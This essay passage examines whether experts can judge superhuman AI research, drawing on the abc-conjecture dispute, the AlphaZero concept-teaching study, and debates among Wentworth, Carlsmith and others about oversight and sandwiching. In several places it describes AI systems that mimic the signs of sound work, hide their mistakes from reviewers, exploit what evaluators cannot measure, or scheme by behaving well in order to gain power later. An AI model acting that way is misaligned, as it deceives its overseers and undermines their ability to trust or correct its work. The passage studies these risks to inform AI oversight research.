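New concepts would most directly create the same gap for experts. James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the equations of electromagnetism in the 1860s, would have had the same trouble as the chemist with Green and Schwarz's 1984 paper. He would have needed relativity, quantum mechanics and a good deal of later mathematics before he could judge any leaf about the gravitino. He could surely have learned all this, but only from books written after his death.

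It is unclear whether AI systems have produced any concepts of this kind. In October 2026, the Fields medalist Peter Scholze thought they had not. He said that AI had answered questions but had developed no new theory, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Peter Scholze will Lösung mathematischer Probleme nicht der KI überlassen* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis proof came out four weeks later. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had explained in March that his field prizes such problems because mathematicians were fairly sure a solution would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

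If Tao was right, the 17 million lines of Lean contain something new, and experts have begun to look for it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that within two days Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explaining the methods to his colleagues, so at least one specialist could already follow some of the proof. Difficulty in reading is a poor sign of new concepts, because bad writing can make even ordinary mathematics "almost impenetrable to human minds", the phrase Hindustan Times used for recent AI papers.

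Length is a weaker reason to expect experts to fail. Someone who read one line of the Riemann proof every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 24 years to finish. Twenty-four people could read it in one year, if they understood each line and someone could combine their reports. Debate could reduce the reading much further, and a computer had already checked this proof.

A more immediate problem may be that a superhuman AI could imitate the signs that experts trust. Referees look at whether the author knows the standard difficulties, whether the argument gets hard where it should, and whether the details fit together, rather than checking every line. Carlsmith illustrates the weakness of this evidence with a murder suspect, Bob, who gives the police a detailed and consistent alibi. An investigator can reasonably believe it, partly because Bob probably couldn't invent so much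 consistent detail. A superintelligence could, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from one.

When a human makes a mistake in a string theory paper, it is usually an accident and often leaves clumsy traces. A system trained on experts' approval may have learned to remove those traces without fixing the mistake. This could happen well before the work is superhuman, since referees have already passed a short physics paper whose central idea, which came from GPT-5, does not do what the paper claims.

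### Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

Mathematicians have once faced a long argument full of new concepts from a human author. The abc conjecture is about whole numbers a and b that have no common factor and add up to c. Multiply together the different primes that divide a, b or c, counting each prime once, and call the product r. For 1 + 8 = 9 the primes are 2 and 3, so r is 6, which is smaller than c. The conjecture implies that this rarely happens by much. For any ε above zero, however small, only finitely many such sums have

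c > r^(1 + ε).

Shinichi Mochizuki developed his theory alone for years before he posted it on his website in 2012. He had already proved an important conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck, which was a reason to take him seriously. But specialists could not use their usual knowledge to judge the papers, because so many of the definitions were new.

In 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt announced that they had found a serious flaw in Mochizuki's argument. The dispute is partly about whether several copies of the same mathematical object can be treated as identical. Scholze and Stix treated them as identical to simplify the argument, and Mochizuki's defenders answer that the theory depends on keeping the copies distinct.

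Publication did not settle the dispute over the proof. In 2020 two of Mochizuki's colleagues in Kyoto announced that it would appear in a journal whose chief editor was Mochizuki. *Latest on abc*, a post on Woit's blog from the same day, quotes Scholze as saying that his judgment had not changed. It also quotes Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who had put considerable effort into checking the proof over several years, as saying that he saw little change in the community's opinion since 2018. The mathematician Ivan Fesenko responded with a long article calling the sceptics incompetent.

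By 2026 most of the field regarded the abc conjecture as still open and Mochizuki's theory as flawed, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*. Hardly any expert wants to discuss it, and Mochizuki and Stix both refuse to talk to journalists. Benjamin Collas, who works in Kyoto and finds many of the theory's concepts useful, is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028, mainly to get people working together on the wider subject. He says the problem is social as well as technical.

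This history gives some support to comparing experts with non-experts. For about six years, experts in the surrounding field could not say whether the proof was right. Most mathematicians who now reject it have probably not worked through it themselves and rely on Scholze and Stix, much as the chemist would have to rely on a string theorist. Whoever is right, some highly trained people have been wrong about the proof for years.

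Scholze and Stix also did something the chemist could not have done. They identified one step in the claimed abc proof and explained why it fails, in terms that other specialists could examine, and this persuaded most of them. So new concepts delayed the experts' judgment more than they prevented it. The delay matters, though, if an AI can write a hundred such theories in the time it takes to judge one. An AI would at least answer questions at any hour, which might have shortened the abc dispute or might only have given both sides better arguments.

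### Experts' own tests

Experts also share most of their language with the systems whose work they judge. A string theorist who can't follow a new formalism can still understand much of what it is supposed to imply. If an AI proposes an unfamiliar criterion for which gauge groups are consistent, the string theorist will know to test it on U(1)^496, and can then ask for a prediction in an unpublished case that is easy to calculate. The chemist could compare the answers but would not have known which questions to ask.

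Such tests become less useful as the work moves further from what people already know. Physicists would then have to learn the new concepts well enough to devise tests that depend on them.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess provides some evidence on whether experts can learn concepts that no human has taught. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to four grandmasters.

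The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguishes lines of play it chooses from ones it rejects. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from human games. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each concept. The concepts had no names, and the researchers did not need to know beforehand what they were looking for.

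Each grandmaster worked on 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They first solved some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Score before | Score after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

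The last column assumes that each player's puzzles were spread evenly over the phases, which fits the percentages exactly. On that assumption, the four players' combined total rose from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52.

All four players improved, which is encouraging, but the numbers are tiny, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle. Everyone saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no untaught group to show how much of the gain came from getting used to this kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues also describe a case in which the learning failed. They had discarded any concept that a second network could not learn, so the study provides little evidence about concepts that are hard to teach. The version published in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, concludes that machine-guided teaching is possible "at the highest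 human level", which seems fair for chess.

The difference between physics and chess matters more than the size of the sample. Chess has complete rules that everyone agrees on, and a computer can test a new idea by playing thousands of games to see whether using it leads to more wins. The grandmasters knew that AlphaZero was stronger than they were, so they could take its moves as correct while they tried to understand them.

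A string theorist learning from an AI would have to judge whether the lesson was true while learning it. The puzzle scores measured how often the players chose the moves AlphaZero would have chosen. This is a good measure of learning in chess because AlphaZero's moves are usually better than the players' own. In string theory, a physicist who came to agree with the AI more often could have understood something, or could have been persuaded of something false.

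Experts also need time to learn new results. In *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes" and that young researchers had had little time to adapt. If AI systems keep producing new theory faster than people can study it, experts could fall further behind even if they can learn any single result.

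### Whether checking is easier than producing

The comparison would matter less if judging research took much less ability than doing it. Leike and Christiano both argue that checking is usually easier. A referee can spend a few days on a paper that took a year to write, and readers can understand ideas they would never have had. Sometimes checking is far easier, as in Carlsmith's example of factoring a large number. Anyone can multiply the proposed factors together to see whether the answer is right, without having to trust whatever produced them.

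John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argued that outsourcing doesn't help a client who lacks expertise. He began with a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The clients don't know that this is impossible, and they take the expert's explanations for obstruction. Trial and error can't fix such a project, Wentworth wrote, because the client can't tell that anything has gone wrong.

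Jonathan Paulson replied that this "proves way too much", since people successfully pay others to think for them all the time. Wentworth answered that in most of those cases, the client could have done the work, only needs to keep up appearances, or is buying something standardised. Doctors can judge other doctors to some extent, even though patients can't do so very well. He gave the example of his uncle, who runs a septic business and hired someone to write an app to track customers. The uncle could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he couldn't tell which programmers were competent, and he couldn't afford to pay one after another to build the whole thing.

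Paulson's best counterexample was the iPhone, which no single person could have designed. Wentworth thought that Steve Jobs could have done any one piece of the design work. Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, gave a more convincing explanation: anyone could see that the phone made calls and played music. They proposed that a non-expert can safely hand over a project if it is achievable, its success is easy to verify, and the non-expert can describe the result well enough to offer a reward for it. Kennedy did not need to understand rockets to see that astronauts had landed on the moon. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine, because nobody then had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked.

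This explains the chemist's problem quite well, because a string theory paper usually offers nothing as easy to see as a moon landing.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, later reviewing Wentworth's post, thought he had been uncharitable. She pointed out that if people could not recognise ideas better than their own, someone who solved a hard problem would have no more success convincing others than someone with a wrong solution. The history of string theory supports her point. Few physicists could have found the anomaly cancellation of 1984, but a large part of the field accepted it within months. But physicists already knew what an anomaly was and had been trying to get rid of it.

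Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "easier". Checking a result usually takes less time than producing it and doesn't require the luck or imagination to find the idea, but it often takes nearly the same knowledge. A referee can check a string theory paper in three days because they have already spent ten years on the subject. Leike and Christiano's argument gives good reason to think that experts can judge results somewhat beyond what they could have found, but much less reason to think that anyone can judge results that rely on concepts they have never learned.

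When AI produces a result, it is less certain that checking takes less time than producing. Four physicists spent a week checking a gluon proof that a model had found in 12 hours. Checking probably took longer because AI had made the proof faster to produce, not because checking had become harder.

Recognising a good idea is also different from ruling out a hidden flaw. The commenter aysja worried that a capable AI could exploit anything about a proposal that people don't know how to measure, and that such failures are hard to see almost by definition. It may be easy to find one convincing sign that a paper is good, but a judge who rewards the paper needs to know that nothing in it is wrong, which requires looking where the AI has not directed attention.

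Steven Byrnes objected that if people are too incompetent to recognise a solution to a problem, they won't solve it themselves either, so their incompetence can't be a reason to prefer human research. He is right about a field that depends on its members recognising each other's good work. But human authors have usually tried to find the truth, and they make the kinds of mistakes that their colleagues know to look for. A community that judges its own work well might still judge an AI's work badly if the AI had learned which mistakes the community overlooks.

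### Carlsmith on what makes research hard to evaluate

Carlsmith asked whether AIs could safely take over alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of his answer depends on how people could judge the results.

He distinguishes two ways to evaluate something, using a string theory textbook as the example. Evaluating the output means reading the book and trying to understand its claims. Evaluating the process means looking at the professors who wrote it, their reputation and the peer review. People normally combine the two, but they have to rely more on what they know about the process as the output gets harder to judge, and the chemist relies on little else.

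With an AI, evaluating the process means finding out how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can judge to tasks they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train an AI on difficulty 1 and check whether it also does honest work at difficulty 2. If it does, that is some evidence that it will do honest work at difficulty 3. Unlike relying on a crowd of chemists, this test doesn't require anyone to understand the hardest problems. Carlsmith warns that the test fails if the AI is scheming, meaning it deliberately behaves well to gain power later. The test could also fail without scheming, if problems of difficulty 3 require something that the easier ones never did.

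He also sorts research by the tests available. Some work can be judged by whether a number goes up, as in an August 2026 study by Anthropic. AI agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception in a model, and the researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect performance it closed. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced researchers. The researchers could learn this without judging the agents' reasoning, though someone had to decide that the score measured deception well.

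Most science has no single measure of success, but experiments and mathematics still constrain it, and Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging it. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, people can only think and argue, and their record is much weaker. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar category, hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. The researchers expect work made up of such tasks to contain errors that nobody detects, even if no AI is scheming.

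Carlsmith groups physics and mathematics with ordinary science, but notes that disputes in theoretical physics are harder to resolve without testable predictions. Within string theory, counting curves on the quintic belongs with ordinary science, but the KKLT dispute is much closer to conceptual research, so superhuman arguments about it would be especially hard to judge.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic overall, partly because he wants AIs that match the best human researchers, rather than the superhuman ones in the analogy, and considers their work substantially easier to evaluate. Those AIs could then run large numbers of experiments to improve oversight methods. Yudkowsky doubts that people can evaluate even human-level work. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, he points out that people spent ten years unable to decide whether he or Christiano was right about alignment, although both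 were honest.

### What sandwiching can predict

Carlsmith suggests a test very close to the case of the chemist. Developers would keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory well enough to judge it directly would then try to reach those results with the AI's help. If some method of oversight succeeded at this, Cotra and Michael hope it would also help string theorists judge work beyond their own level.

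There are decent reasons to share this hope. No step in debate or decomposition refers to the limits of human knowledge. Both methods need a judge who can rule on the leaves and an AI that can find good ones, and these conditions could hold whether or not the research goes beyond what humans know. A physicist from another field may also be a good model for a string theorist facing slightly superhuman work, because both know most of the background but lack particular concepts. Experts could also cross a large gap gradually by studying each result before moving to the next. Kosoy thinks handing research over to AI might work if people took it one step at a time and reflected at length on each proposal.

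The main reason to doubt that an AI could explain superhuman work to experts is that it would have no existing teaching material to draw on. An AI that explains the gravitino to a physicist can use forty years of textbooks, lectures, exercises and answers to students' questions, written by people who knew where beginners get confused. It would have to invent the explanation for a concept that no human has learned, and nobody could tell it whether that explanation was faithful.

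This makes success in a sandwiching experiment ambiguous. The method might work because it helps people reason about unfamiliar arguments, or only because it passes on explanations that experts had already written. Suppose a method that helps people reason would succeed in 90% of such experiments, and one that only passes on explanations would succeed in 80%. A success then barely changes the odds that the method helps people reason, multiplying them by 90/80, or about 1.1. If no explanations existed and the second kind of method would succeed only 20% of the time, a success would multiply those odds by 4.5.

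The AlphaZero study is more informative than most here because no human had explained those concepts before. But it tested whether experts could use what they learned, not whether they could judge if any of it was false.

One reader of Wentworth's post proposed training an AI only on texts from before a breakthrough, such as information theory, and checking whether it arrives at something equivalent. Judges who don't know the later theory could try to evaluate the AI's version. The AI would have no textbook to draw on, and experts today could still grade the outcome. The reader admitted that there may be too few suitable breakthroughs and too little good historical data. An AI trained only on old texts might also be too weak to discover anything.

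Failure would also be hard to interpret, because physicists from other fields who could not reach the string theory results might have lacked background that every string theorist has. Recording which leaves they got wrong would make the experiment more useful. Mistakes about standard definitions would be weak evidence about experts, but it would be more worrying if they misjudged whether an unfamiliar approximation is good enough, since the KKLT dispute shows that experts have trouble judging this too.

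Sandwiching also inherits the experts' errors. In the 1990s, a panel might well have marked a judge wrong for saying that U(1)^496 was inconsistent, and researchers would then have revised the method until judges stopped saying so. An experiment that scores people by their agreement with experts can show that a method brings them up to expert level, but their scores would fall if the method took them past it.
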